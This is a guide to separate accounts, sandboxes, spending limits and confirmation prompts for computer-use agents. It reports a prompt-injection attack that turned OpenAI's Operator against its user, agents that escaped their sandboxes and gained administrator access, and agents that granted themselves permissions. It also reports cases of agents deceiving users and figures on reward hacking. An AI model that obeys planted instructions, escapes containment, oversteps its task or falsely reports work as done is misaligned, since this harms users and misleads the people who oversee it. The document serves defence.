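# Separate short-lived accounts, removed payment details and restricted access for computer-use agents

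## What a computer-use agent can reach

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, in a browser or on a desktop. Someone types a request, such as "book me the 9:40 train" or "copy these invoices into the accounting system", and the agent opens pages, fills in forms and presses buttons until it finishes or gets stuck. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer models that do this, and Perplexity builds an agent into its browser, Comet. The main attraction is that an agent can try to use any site or program a person can work by hand, even one that wasn't built for agents.

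A computer-use agent can use whatever the signed-in account can use, whether or not the task calls for it. This may not matter much in a search for cheap flights, but it matters in a high-risk workflow, meaning a task in which a wrong or manipulated action could cost money, expose private data or be hard to undo. Users can make such work safer by restricting the agent's access before it starts. They can give the agent its own account (an agent account), set its access to expire automatically, remove saved cards and unrelated services, and limit the sites it can visit.

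### From screenshot to click

The model never touches the computer directly. It usually runs on the provider's servers, and a separate program sits between it and the screen. Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes the exchange as a loop:

1. The program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot of the current screen.
2. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a click, a scroll or some text to type.
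3. The program carries out that action in the browser or on the desktop.
4. The program takes a new screenshot and sends it back, and the model proposes the next action.

A proposed action is data that has no effect until the program executes it. A reply proposing a click on a search box might contain the word "click", two coordinates on a 1000 by 1000 grid, and a short note on the click's purpose. The program converts the coordinates into pixels and clicks. Google's reply can also include a safety label that marks the action as allowed, blocked or in need of the user's confirmation, but the program has to act on the label. Because the program executes every action, a rule that it enforces at that point holds even when the model's judgment is bad.

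Newer systems can take several actions in one turn, so a person watching probably won't have time to intervene after each click. According to Anthropic's developer page *Computer use tool*, the Claude models can return a batch of actions, such as a click, some typing and a request for a new screenshot. Because a batch can complete a whole multistep action, Anthropic tells developers who want a human to approve consequential actions to put the check before each action in the batch. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts, which can combine many actions with loops and conditions.

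Consumer products run the same loop. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the browser view, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating Amazon. Anything visible in the browser view therefore leaves the machine, even if it is unrelated to the task.

### Acting as the signed-in user

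When a person signs in to a site, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to every later request. The site then treats that browser as signed in for a period called a session. It checks the cookie, which is the same whether a person or an agent is using the browser. An agent using that browser can therefore see the same pages and take the same actions as the account's owner, without needing the password.

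Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post on browsers of this kind, says that an agent that shares the user's passwords, cookies and locally stored data is "basically the user", while one that shares none of them might as well be on another machine. The model doesn't have to see any of these secrets to use them, because when it directs the browser to a site, the browser attaches the user's cookies as usual. An assurance that the password is never sent to the AI therefore doesn't rule out the agent acting in accounts where the user is already logged in.

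In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers and browser add-ons with built-in agents. All seven agents could read pages personalised for the user, although ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode could do so only if the user had logged in. Fewer could act on pages. Claude for Chrome would click and type when asked, while Firefox's AI mode apparently could not.

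Most sites today can't tell whether a person or an agent is clicking, though that may change. The session check doesn't distinguish them, and the browser's label for itself doesn't help much, since Comet identifies itself as Google Chrome (Educated Guesswork points out that some ordinary browsers do this too, to avoid broken pages). But agents behave differently from people. In *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026), seven browsing agents and a group of humans booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a specially built website, and their typing, scrolling and mouse movement separated the agents from the people. Wang's detector caught all seven agents, while the bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for many websites, caught one. Agents can also declare themselves. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) describes a Cloudflare protocol that lets an agent identify itself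 with a cryptographic signature. Even then, detection would show only that software is clicking, not whether the account's owner wanted that particular click.

A federal appeals court in the United States has also treated the agent's access as the user's. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet's shopping in customers' accounts. The district court temporarily barred the agent from the site after finding strong evidence that Perplexity itself had accessed the accounts without Amazon's authorization, The Fashion Law reports. The appeals court reversed that decision on August 4, 2026, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). It found Amazon unlikely to win under two anti-hacking laws because it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping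 tools* calls this the first decision by a federal appeals court on agents acting for users. The court left the ruling in place in September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction and doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing, but users can't count on a site to treat the agent as a separate party.

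### What an everyday browser holds

Browsers keep a person's data in a profile. Mozilla's *Profiles, Shmofiles* lists what a Firefox profile contains: browsing history, cookies, saved passwords, bookmarks, extensions, and security and device settings. Browsers also store names, addresses and often payment cards for autofill. An agent that works in a person's everyday profile starts with access to all of this data.

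The open sessions matter most because the agent can use them without signing in. Many people stay signed in to their email for months, and other sites send password-reset links there, so an open mailbox can give the agent access to accounts that the profile doesn't otherwise hold. Where a session has expired, the browser can fill in a saved password and the agent can submit the form. Some of the agents that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested could read the contents of password fields, which the browser masks on screen. Extensions, which are small programs added to the browser, may include a password manager or a cryptocurrency wallet with its own storage. Files are outside the profile, but any upload button opens a file picker that shows them.

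An agent that controls a whole desktop can reach more. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) lists SSH keys (files that let a computer log in to servers), access tokens for online services, private documents and connections to a company's internal systems. It uses the term "ambient authority" for the way an agent inherits all the privileges of the user or machine it controls. The paper also measures how much of this access is needed for the tasks in OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks for testing agents. The bare machine exposed over 100,000 files and more than 400 system calls (requests a program can make to the operating system). Both humans and the agent used roughly a quarter of the system calls and touched orders of magnitude fewer files than were exposed. The gap is probably wider on a real person's computer, which has years of accumulated files.

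### On the user's desktop or apart from it

How much a computer-use agent can reach depends on where it runs. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between agents that run as an extension in the user's own browser, in a fresh browser on the user's machine, and in a remote browser hosted by a provider. Other agents control the entire desktop.

| Where the agent runs | The user's sessions and saved passwords | The user's files |
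|---|---|---|
| Extension in the everyday browser | Yes | Depends on its permissions |
| Fresh browser on the user's machine | None until someone signs in | Yes |
| Remote hosted browser | None at first, though some services keep earlier sign-ins | No |
| The user's own desktop | Yes, through any browser the user permits | Yes, through permitted programs |

Claude's desktop mode is an example of the riskiest arrangement. Anthropic's help page *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". A sandbox is a walled-off space in which a program can run without affecting anything outside. Instead, Claude asks permission before it uses each application, and Anthropic blocks some kinds by default, such as trading platforms. But if Claude clicks a link in a permitted email program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never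 permitted Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but can't stop the link from opening.

The same company recommends that developers run the agent in a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) or a container, a lighter form of the same separation. Google and OpenAI give similar advice. This isolation keeps the agent apart from the user's own files and programs. People sometimes skip it because it is more convenient to use their everyday computer, which already has their documents, open windows and half-finished work.

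### Isolation stops at the account

An isolated environment protects what is on the user's machine, but it doesn't limit what an agent can do in an online account. Once someone signs the agent in to a mailbox from inside a virtual machine, the agent can read and send mail just as it could from the user's laptop, and deleting the virtual machine afterwards won't recall any mail it has sent.

TClone is designed to undo what agents do. It copies a live desktop, lets the agent work in the copy, and discards the copy if the work goes badly. But Huang and colleagues say it cannot roll back sent emails or online payments. For those, they suggest cutting the copy's network access, delaying the action or asking for approval first.

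*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a real attack in which a researcher turned Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked in a remote hosted browser, against its user. The user asked the agent to look into an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Text planted in the issue led the agent to the attacker's page. Following instructions there, the agent opened the settings page of another site where the user was already signed in, copied personal details and pasted them into a box on the attacker's page. The attack did not require escaping the isolated browser.

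Isolation can also fail to contain an agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes an incident during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI. OpenAI's agents, running in separate sandboxes, used a shared software-download service to get around their network restrictions. They broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. This was an extreme case, with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. Isolation is still worth using because it protects the user's files, but the incident is a reason to limit the account too.

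### Manipulation and overreach

The Operator attack was a prompt injection, which uses text or images in a page, message or file to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. It works because the model receives the user's request and the page's content as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a harmless example from Educated Guesswork, a user asks for the cheapest room at a hotel, but the hotel's page contains a line, written as if by the user, saying they have changed their mind and want a big suite. The agent may then book the suite. A site can hide such a line inside a picture, where a human visitor would not notice it. Anthropic trains Claude to resist these attacks and scans screenshots for them, but warns that Claude will still sometimes follow commands in a page over the user's own.

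Agents also go wrong without an attacker. They misread a page, or do more than the task needs because that is the quickest way to finish it. For example, a phone agent setting an alarm might get a pop-up asking for access to the user's contacts, and tap "Allow" to dismiss it and finish the task. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) studies this kind of overreach in agents that operate phones through the screen, and notes that earlier tests checked only whether an agent could get past the pop-up, not whether it should have granted the permission. How often agents err or fall for manipulation affects which tasks deserve precautions. It matters less for the design of those precautions, because an account that can't pay prevents a purchase in either case.

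### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, an old idea in computer security, a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Phones routinely work this way. Android, for example, stops one app from opening another app's private files. An app's developer knows what the app does, so they can list its permissions in advance, and the user can check them.

An agent has no such list, because the user sets its task in a sentence and can change it in the next. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, another site for programmers, that the work is finished. Under least privilege, the agent could open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but could reach nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that rule before the user gave the instruction. If the user then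 asks for a summary of the issue, the rule has to change, and by then the agent has read text from strangers that might influence the new rule.

Working through a screen makes this worse because the program that executes the agent's actions receives commands like "click at 405, 157", and the same click could open a filter or send a payment. A rule about clicks and keystrokes therefore can't express "don't buy anything". A second AI model could judge each action, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that it would also be unpredictable and open to the same tricks. The paper acknowledges that better-trained models stop many attacks, and that outside limits take effort and sometimes get in the way of the task. It still recommends setting limits outside the model, where they apply whether a harmful action comes from an attacker, an error or the model's own goals.

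No one has a general method for turning a written instruction into exactly the permissions it requires. But sites already divide permissions into useful units such as reading, commenting and paying. A GitLab account limited to one project can't open the owner's other private projects, whatever the agent clicks. The agent can still comment on every issue in that project, which is more access than the task needs.

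## Deciding which workflows need these precautions

Limiting an agent's account takes time and isn't worth it for many tasks. An agent that compares train times on a public site, in a browser with no accounts signed in, can do little harm beyond wasting a few minutes. The same agent in a company's purchasing account can spend the company's money, so it's worth working out what could go wrong before the agent starts.

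### Sorting a task

The sorting starts from the account's permissions, since all of them are open to the agent.

1. List every account the agent will be able to use, including any others that are open in the same browser.
2. For each account, write down what it can spend, disclose, change and delete.
3. Beside each entry, write how someone would undo the damage, how long that would take and whose help they would need.
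4. Mark the entries that the task needs.
5. If any entry would be both costly and hard to undo, treat the task as a high-risk workflow. Remove whatever the task doesn't need, and put a limit or a human check on the rest.

For an agent that reorders office supplies from an online shop, the list might look like this:

| | What the account allows | Can someone undo it? | Does the task need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
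| Spend | Orders up to the saved card's limit | Often, if the shop accepts returns | Yes, but only small orders |
| Disclose | Order history, colleagues' names, delivery addresses | No | Only the office address |
| Change | Password, contact email, delivery address | Yes, if someone notices before losing access | No |
| Delete | Saved shopping lists | Perhaps, with the shop's help | No |

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report, similarly ranks tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. It counts a mistake as easily reversed if the fix takes a few minutes, which is a sensible threshold for other users too.

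Undoing a mistake also depends on noticing it in time. Operator once set a medication reminder for the wrong date. A user can correct that in seconds, but has to spot the error before the dose is due. Disclosure is worse because nobody can take data back from a stranger who has read it. A login that can only view payroll records therefore belongs on the high-risk list, even though it can't move money.

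The list of actions in OpenAI's integration guide for developers can help with step 5. The user has to take over to complete a password change. The agent must ask just before it deletes data, sends a message, confirms a financial transaction or changes sharing settings. For some other actions, including uploading a file, permission in the original request can be enough. The undo test suggests a stricter rule for uploads, because a file sent to the wrong site is about as hard to recall as an email.

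Vague requests make step 4 nearly impossible. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product the company has since withdrawn, warns against prompts like "Check my email and handle everything." A user who asks for this can't rule out any mailbox permission as unnecessary, so the request needs narrowing before anyone can classify it.

### What the developers advise

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all urge care with money and private data. They differ on whether to keep an agent away from sensitive accounts or give it access and have it ask before acting.

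Anthropic mostly advises keeping its agents away from sensitive workflows. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* strongly advises against using the browser agent to manage financial accounts, handle contracts, process medical information, access work accounts that contain sensitive company data, or work on sites that hold other people's personal information. For desktop use, Anthropic gives nearly the same list and tells users not to give Claude access to banking, healthcare or government apps.

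OpenAI is more permissive. Its *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* suggests having the agent sign in to a utility account to compare plans, or reconcile invoices and update records in accounting software. ChatGPT is supposed to ask before any step that is hard to reverse or creates a financial or legal commitment. For desktop use, OpenAI tells users to keep sensitive apps closed unless the task requires them, and to stay present when the agent accesses payment or credential settings.

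Google gives developers sample instructions that also require the model to ask the user before taking certain actions. Its list of actions is broader than OpenAI's and includes logging in to any account and downloading any file.

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank and investment accounts | Strongly advises against | Ask before each transaction | Ask before opening records or moving money |
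| Medical information | Strongly advises against | Ask before medical-care actions | Ask before opening or changing records |
| Contracts and terms | Strongly advises against | Ask before a legal commitment | Ask before accepting |
| Work accounts | Strongly advises against if they hold sensitive company data | Suggests bookkeeping as a use | Ask before signing in |

Microsoft's *Use the computer use tool for agents (Preview)* gives the strictest advice. It tells developers to run the agent only on virtual machines with no access to sensitive data or critical resources, and doesn't recommend it for production work. Taken literally, that rules out almost everything in the table. But the page covers computer-use-preview, a model OpenAI released to developers in March 2025, so some of the caution is probably due to the model's age.

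Anthropic doesn't list ordinary shopping among the tasks to avoid, but its *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) tells developers to have the agent ask before making a purchase. OpenAI and Google want the same.

A developer's list describes its current product, and products change quickly. By January 2025, OpenAI had trained Operator to refuse banking transactions altogether. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said that the browser couldn't sign in to sites, use autofill or complete payments. Within months, OpenAI had allowed sign-ins and was listing payments among the steps that need confirmation. A payment to the wrong person was no less harmful after these changes, so users have good reason to decide for themselves which workflows need precautions.

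Anyone judging an app built on these models should also ask which safeguards its developer left on. Google's tool has seven built-in safety policies, covering matters such as payments, messages and account creation, and developers can switch some of them off. Its check for prompt injection is off unless the developer turns it on.

### How often agents go wrong

The rate of harmful prompt injections depends on how often an agent encounters an attack and how often the attack works, but most published tests measure only the attack's success rate.

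In Anthropic's internal tests of Claude in Chrome, attacks on the Opus 4.8 model succeeded less than 0.08% of the time. Anthropic kept the product's other safeguards in place and used a combination of attack techniques already known to work. It warns that new kinds of attack could succeed more often. Opus 4.8 is also older than Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic now offers.

Independent results vary far more. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI risks that includes a test of resistance to prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers with up to 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's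 Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Gray Swan allowed repeated attempts and didn't limit the test to browsers. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 2.3% within 15 attempts would mean about 1 in 650 per attempt, and 94.3% would mean about 1 in 6. These are only rough estimates, since attackers learn from failed attempts. Choosing a well-defended model can greatly reduce the risk.

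An agent still isn't safe to leave in a sensitive account. In a contest that Gray Swan reported in its *Latest News* in March 2026, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. In an earlier contest, which Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, instructions hidden in websites or PDF files, the kind a browsing agent meets, worked 27.1% of the time, while direct attacks worked 5.7% of the time, as Inc. Russia reported in August 2025. Those models are now old, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than the rates themselves. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, adds that 15% to 50% of successful attacks also worked on other models, so an attacker may not need to know which agent will read the page.

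To measure ordinary mistakes, OpenAI tested Operator, before adding its safeguards, on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which users could have reversed within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two cases of labels wrongly removed from many emails, the misdated medication reminder and a wrong item in a food order. Only one of the five cost money, so removing the saved card would not have prevented the other four. Today's models are much more capable and probably make fewer such errors.

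Some failures look more deliberate. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. The catalogue covers only known cases and gives no total number of runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

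Gray Swan's tracker provides a rate for one kind of misconduct, reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well on a task without really doing it. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, the lowest rate, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, iAfrica reports. Google recommends Gemini 3.8 Flash for computer use.

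These rates measure how often agents game tests, so they shouldn't be used to estimate how often an agent will buy the wrong thing. They are relevant to how far to trust an agent's account of its own work. An agent that cuts corners may report an order as placed when it wasn't, and OpenAI advises developers to check the actual outcome instead of relying on the model's final answer. Gray Swan also warns that agents have chances to cheat many times a day, so even a small rate adds up.

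### An illustrative calculation

A simple sum can show whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose an agent reorders supplies 12 times a year and 1 run in 1,000 goes badly. These numbers are invented, because none of the tests above measures how often an agent makes a bad purchase. If the account holds a card with a $10,000 limit, and a bad run can cost no more than that limit, the expected loss is at most:

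12 × 1/1,000 × $10,000 = $120 a year

With a $200 cap on each run, perhaps from a virtual card (a card number with its own spending limit), it falls to:

12 × 1/1,000 × $200 = $2.40 a year

The cap therefore saves up to $117.60. If setting it up and maintaining it takes $60 of someone's time each year, it pays for itself. To find the break-even point, replace 1/1,000 with an unknown rate *p* and set the saving equal to the cost:

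12 × *p* × ($10,000 − $200) = $60

This gives *p* = 60/117,600, or about 1 bad run in 1,960. The precautions save more than they cost only when bad runs are more frequent than that.

The break-even rate depends heavily on how much a bad run loses. With a $1,000 card, it rises to 1 in 160. The calculation also assumes that every bad run empties the card. An attacker might manage that, but an agent that orders the wrong toner loses only the price of the toner. If that is under $200, the cap saves nothing. Operator's wrong food order was 1 mistake in 100 tasks, a far higher rate than 1 in 1,960, but a $200 cap wouldn't have stopped it.

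An attack success rate needs to be multiplied by the share of runs that encounter an attack before it goes into the calculation. If 1 run in 10 encountered an attack, and 0.08% of attacks worked, then 1 run in 12,500 would be successfully attacked. On financial grounds alone, that risk wouldn't justify spending $60 a year on precautions.

But money is only the first row of the sorting table. The sum leaves out leaked data, which may matter more than the purchase, as well as changed or deleted records and the hours someone spends on the phone to a bank. It also leaves out possible refunds and the risk that a cap blocks a legitimate order, both of which weaken the case for precautions. Expected loss also treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10,000 as equivalent to losing $10 for certain, and many households would pay more than $10 to avoid that chance.

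### Confirmation compared with limited access

There is a good case for making the agent ask before every risky step, which might remove the need to limit the account. Anthropic calls human confirmation "the single most effective mitigation against prompt injection". It needs little setup, and it can catch mistakes that no spending cap or permission setting would. A cap won't block an order for the wrong toner if the price is within the limit, and an account that can email one supplier can usually email another, but a person who reads the order or the address can spot the error.

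The best available numbers come from OpenAI's work on Operator. On 607 tasks in 20 risky categories, the model asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it and went ahead without asking in about 1 in 12. OpenAI says confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

Neither figure shows how well people review what they approve. The 92% measures how often the model asked for confirmation. OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at 90%, but because the two figures are so close, it may have assumed that users stop every mistake they are asked about. The system card doesn't include a test of how many bad requests people catch when they review a mix of good and bad ones. Without that evidence, it's hard to say how much confirmation protects a tired or distracted user.

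There are some indirect reasons for doubt. OpenAI built a "watch mode" that paused Operator on sensitive sites, such as email, when the user became inactive or left the page, presumably because it expected some users to stop paying attention. False alarms could make this worse, because people who have dismissed many needless warnings are likely to read the next one less carefully. Operator's monitor for prompt injection wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. At that rate, if a task takes 50 screens and the errors are independent, about 15% of harmless tasks would be stopped at least once.

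Users can also switch confirmation off, or never switch it on. The newer version of Claude's browser side panel defaults to "Automatically approve", in which Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when something seems to need approval. A user who wants to review every action has to choose "Manually approve". Automatic approval makes long tasks far more convenient, but it leaves the decision about when to ask to software that an attacker may be trying to fool.

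When the agent asks the user for confirmation also matters, especially for private data. Google's sample instructions tell the agent to fill in a form completely and ask before clicking the final button, though they separately require it to ask before revealing a card number or similar identifier. OpenAI wants the agent to ask before typing any sensitive data into a form, because it counts typing the data as sending it. OpenAI's rule is safer, since a web page can read text as soon as it appears in a box. Asking early still doesn't stop the agent from reading private pages along the way.

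Restricted access protects data even when nobody is watching the agent. If the agent's account can't open the payroll system, payroll data stays safe whether or not the agent asks before acting. This matters more as agents work unattended. ChatGPT's cloud browser, for example, can keep working after the user closes the computer. Anthropic tells desktop users not to treat Claude's trained caution as a substitute for blocking sensitive apps. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, its chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended giving agents only the access a task requires, The Decoder reported.

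Limits take effort to set up, sometimes block legitimate work, and don't prevent misuse of whatever access remains. They also need testing, because a setting can fail without anyone noticing.

Anthropic recommends both confirmation and limiting the damage from a successful attack, which it calls "as important as preventing the injection itself". For a high-risk workflow, it makes sense to limit the account first and use confirmation for what remains. The agent then has fewer dangerous actions to ask about, so the person has a better chance of reading each request properly. In the supplies example, a $200 cap and an account with no other services rule out the worst losses. The agent can still order the wrong toner, but the person who approves the order might catch the mistake.

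## Creating an account for one purpose

Someone setting up an agent to reorder an office's toner and paper from one shop could give it a new browser profile, its own user account on the computer, a separate machine or a new account at the shop. Each option keeps the agent away from different things, although people describe any of them as giving the agent "its own account".

### Levels of separation

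A new browser profile takes a minute to create. It starts empty, so the agent can't use accounts that a person is still logged into in their everyday profile. Anthropic recommends a separate profile without access to sensitive accounts. Google lists a dedicated profile with limited permissions as one acceptable place to run an agent, alongside a virtual machine or a container. But both profiles belong to the same operating-system user, so the file picker still shows that person's documents, and an agent that controls the whole desktop can open a window in the everyday profile.

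A separate operating-system user also protects the files. Programs normally inherit the rights of the account that starts them, as IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains, so an agent running as an ordinary user can't open someone else's private folders. *What the agent may do*, a guide from AskUI, which makes software-testing agents, recommends a dedicated user with no administrator rights and nothing personal in its profile, which rules out a private mail program or a browser signed in with saved passwords. The agent can still use shared folders, any program available to all users, and the local network.

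A virtual machine separates the entire operating system, so if a flaw lets the agent's programs break out of their user account, they are still inside the simulated computer. It takes more memory and setup than a separate user account, and people often weaken the separation by sharing a folder or the clipboard with the real machine to make copying files easier.

After an agent signs in to a website, its account there determines what it can do. A new account at an online shop starts with no order history, saved addresses or payment card. Many business services also let an administrator add members to a shared company account, each with their own login and role. The agent's role might let it fill a basket but require a manager to place the order. The agent can still see whatever the company shares with everyone in that role.

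| Level | What it keeps from the agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New browser profile | Open sessions, saved passwords and autofill data in the everyday profile | The user's files and every power of any site account the agent signs in to |
| Separate operating-system user | Other users' private files and program data | Shared folders, the network and site accounts |
| Virtual machine | Files and programs on the real computer | Any shared folders, the network and site accounts |
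| New site account | The person's orders, messages and cards at that site | Files and other open sessions on the machine |
| Limited seat in a business account | Actions outside its role | Everything the role allows, including shared company data |

A new browser profile changes little if it is signed in to the old account. If someone makes a clean profile for the supplies agent and signs in to the shop with their usual login, the order history, delivery addresses and saved card all reappear, because the shop keeps them on its own servers. The agent loses access to the person's other sites, which helps, but it can still do everything at the shop that it could do before. If the person also signs in to the browser itself, synchronisation may copy their saved passwords and extensions into the new profile, removing most of that benefit.

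These levels therefore need to be combined. For a high-risk workflow, an agent that works only in a browser should have at least a limited site account in its own browser profile. An agent that controls the desktop also needs a separate operating-system user or a virtual machine.

### Setting up the account

A person should create the account, since this involves accepting the site's terms and choosing who can recover the login.

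1. Write the purpose in one sentence and name the person responsible for the account.
2. Choose the lowest role that can do the task.
3. Register with an email address that serves only this account.
4. Set up account recovery through a mailbox and phone that the agent can't reach.
5. Leave out services, contacts and addresses that the task doesn't need.
6. Record what access the account has, who approved it and when it should end.

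The account's purpose should be narrow enough that unrelated activity is easy to notice. A purchase of headphones would look wrong in an account meant to "reorder toner and paper for the Leeds office, up to $200 an order", but not in one meant to "handle purchasing". The person responsible for the account receives its alerts and closes it when the work ends. The agent's developer won't do this. Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for the purchases, messages and data changes Claude makes for them.

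The simplest way to find the lowest role that works is to start with the weakest one, run the task, and move up only when the agent can't do something the task requires. It helps to read the site's list of permissions, since an "editor" role may include exporting the customer list or inviting new users. AskUI advises read-only access when the agent only checks something. If one job needs an administrator role, AskUI gives that job its own account so that the others don't inherit the role.

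The account's email address should deliver to a mailbox that the responsible person reads and the agent can't open, because password resets go there. The person also gets the order confirmations and can notice a wrong purchase even if the agent reports that everything went well. An alias of the person's normal address can do this without a new mailbox, although some sites reject aliases. If the agent has to read shipping notices, a mail rule can forward only those to a mailbox that holds nothing else.

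People tend to forget how many ways there are to recover an account. Besides the email address, a site may accept a phone number, printed backup codes, security questions or a tap on a device that is already signed in. An agent on a laptop may be able to read a code sent by text message, because many laptops display the phone's messages. For each recovery method, the person should check whether the code would ever appear on a screen the agent can see.

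New accounts also tend to include extra services, such as the file storage, calendar and contact list that come with a Google or Microsoft mailbox. These are harmless while empty, but not once a colleague shares a folder with the account. It's best to decline any offer to import contacts, because one of Operator's mistakes in OpenAI's tests was emailing the wrong person, and an address book with only one supplier in it will suggest fewer wrong recipients.

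The record can be short:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Reorder toner and paper for the Leeds office |
| Responsible person | The office manager |
| Role | Buyer, with no power to add users or change addresses |
| Reach | One shop, one delivery address |
| Email and recovery | The office manager's mailbox and phone |
| Approved and ends | December 7, 2026 to March 31, 2027 |

A record is useful only if someone later compares it with the account. AskUI keeps its agents' permitted tools in project files, so colleagues see any change before accepting it. If a test starts to need to run commands, AskUI treats that as a reason to question the test's design. Larger organisations can automate some of the comparison. In *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle*, Gerke describes a new feature of Entra, Microsoft's system for managing identities and access at work, that reports daily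 on accounts whose actual permissions differ from the intended ones. A public preview also automatically creates agents' identities, adjusts their permissions and removes the identities when nobody needs them.

The advice to use a separate account follows from how permissions work. There is little direct evidence of how often one would have prevented a real incident, and Anthropic and AskUI recommend separation without measuring how many losses it prevents.

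### Microsoft's separate accounts for agents

Microsoft has built some of this separation into Windows, though the details have changed several times in a year. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced agent accounts, which are Windows user accounts created for agents so that the system can tell an agent's actions from the person's. The agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate desktop that runs while the person keeps using their own. The first product to use it was Copilot Actions, which Microsoft began offering in November 2025 to people who test early versions of Windows, except in the European Economic Area (Microsoft, 2025).

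Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a help page last updated that December, describes the workspace as a preview that is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it is then on for everyone who uses the computer. The agent account can't read most of the person's folders. With consent, it can read and write in six: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In newer preview versions, the person can choose for each agent to always allow this access, be asked every time or never allow it.

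That choice covers all six folders, so an agent given access to read one price list in Downloads can also open the tax returns in Documents. A person could refuse access and copy the price list into the computer's public folder, which agent accounts can already open, but then every other user and agent on the machine can open it too. The agent can also run any program installed for all users, so an administrator who wants to keep the agent from running a program has to install that program only for particular people.

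Connectors have a similar problem. A connector is a small program that links an agent to an app or a system tool, and Windows runs many of them under the agent's account, away from the person's files, stored credentials and open windows. According to Microsoft, however, the person grants file access to the app that uses the connectors, so if one connector requests access and the person agrees, every other connector in that app can reach the files too. All of them can use the internet by default, so a connector the person never thought about could read a file and send it elsewhere.

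In June 2026, Microsoft previewed a broader system called Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which enforces limits on agents from outside the model. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) described several levels of containment. The lightest runs a single program inside the person's own desktop with restricted access to files and websites. A stronger level gives the agent a separate desktop under a distinct Windows user. At first, it couldn't run anything interactive, so it didn't suit agents that work by clicking. InfoQ (2026) reported that some early commentators were wary of treating the preview as a finished security product.

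MXC reached general release on October 7, 2026. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* reports that its session containers, which have a separate Windows user, now have their own desktop and clipboard and let agents work with ordinary apps. In June, Microsoft listed a test version of Windows as the minimum requirement for these containers, so an administrator should check that each computer supports them.

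MXC works only in apps whose developers have adopted it, and only for the parts they choose to contain. Clubic reports that GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex have adopted it, and that Anthropic's Claude Code and Perplexity are due to follow. Even in an app that uses MXC, the agent may not have its own account. In the coding-agent example in Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the agent runs in the user's own session, and only its tools and the code it executes may run inside containers. Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, says that the ability to tell an agent's activity from a person's using Entra is still to come.

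Someone judging a product that advertises MXC support should therefore ask which kind of container it uses. They can also check in Task Manager, which can show the Windows user each program is running as. If the agent's browser is running under the person's own username, the agent doesn't have a separate account.

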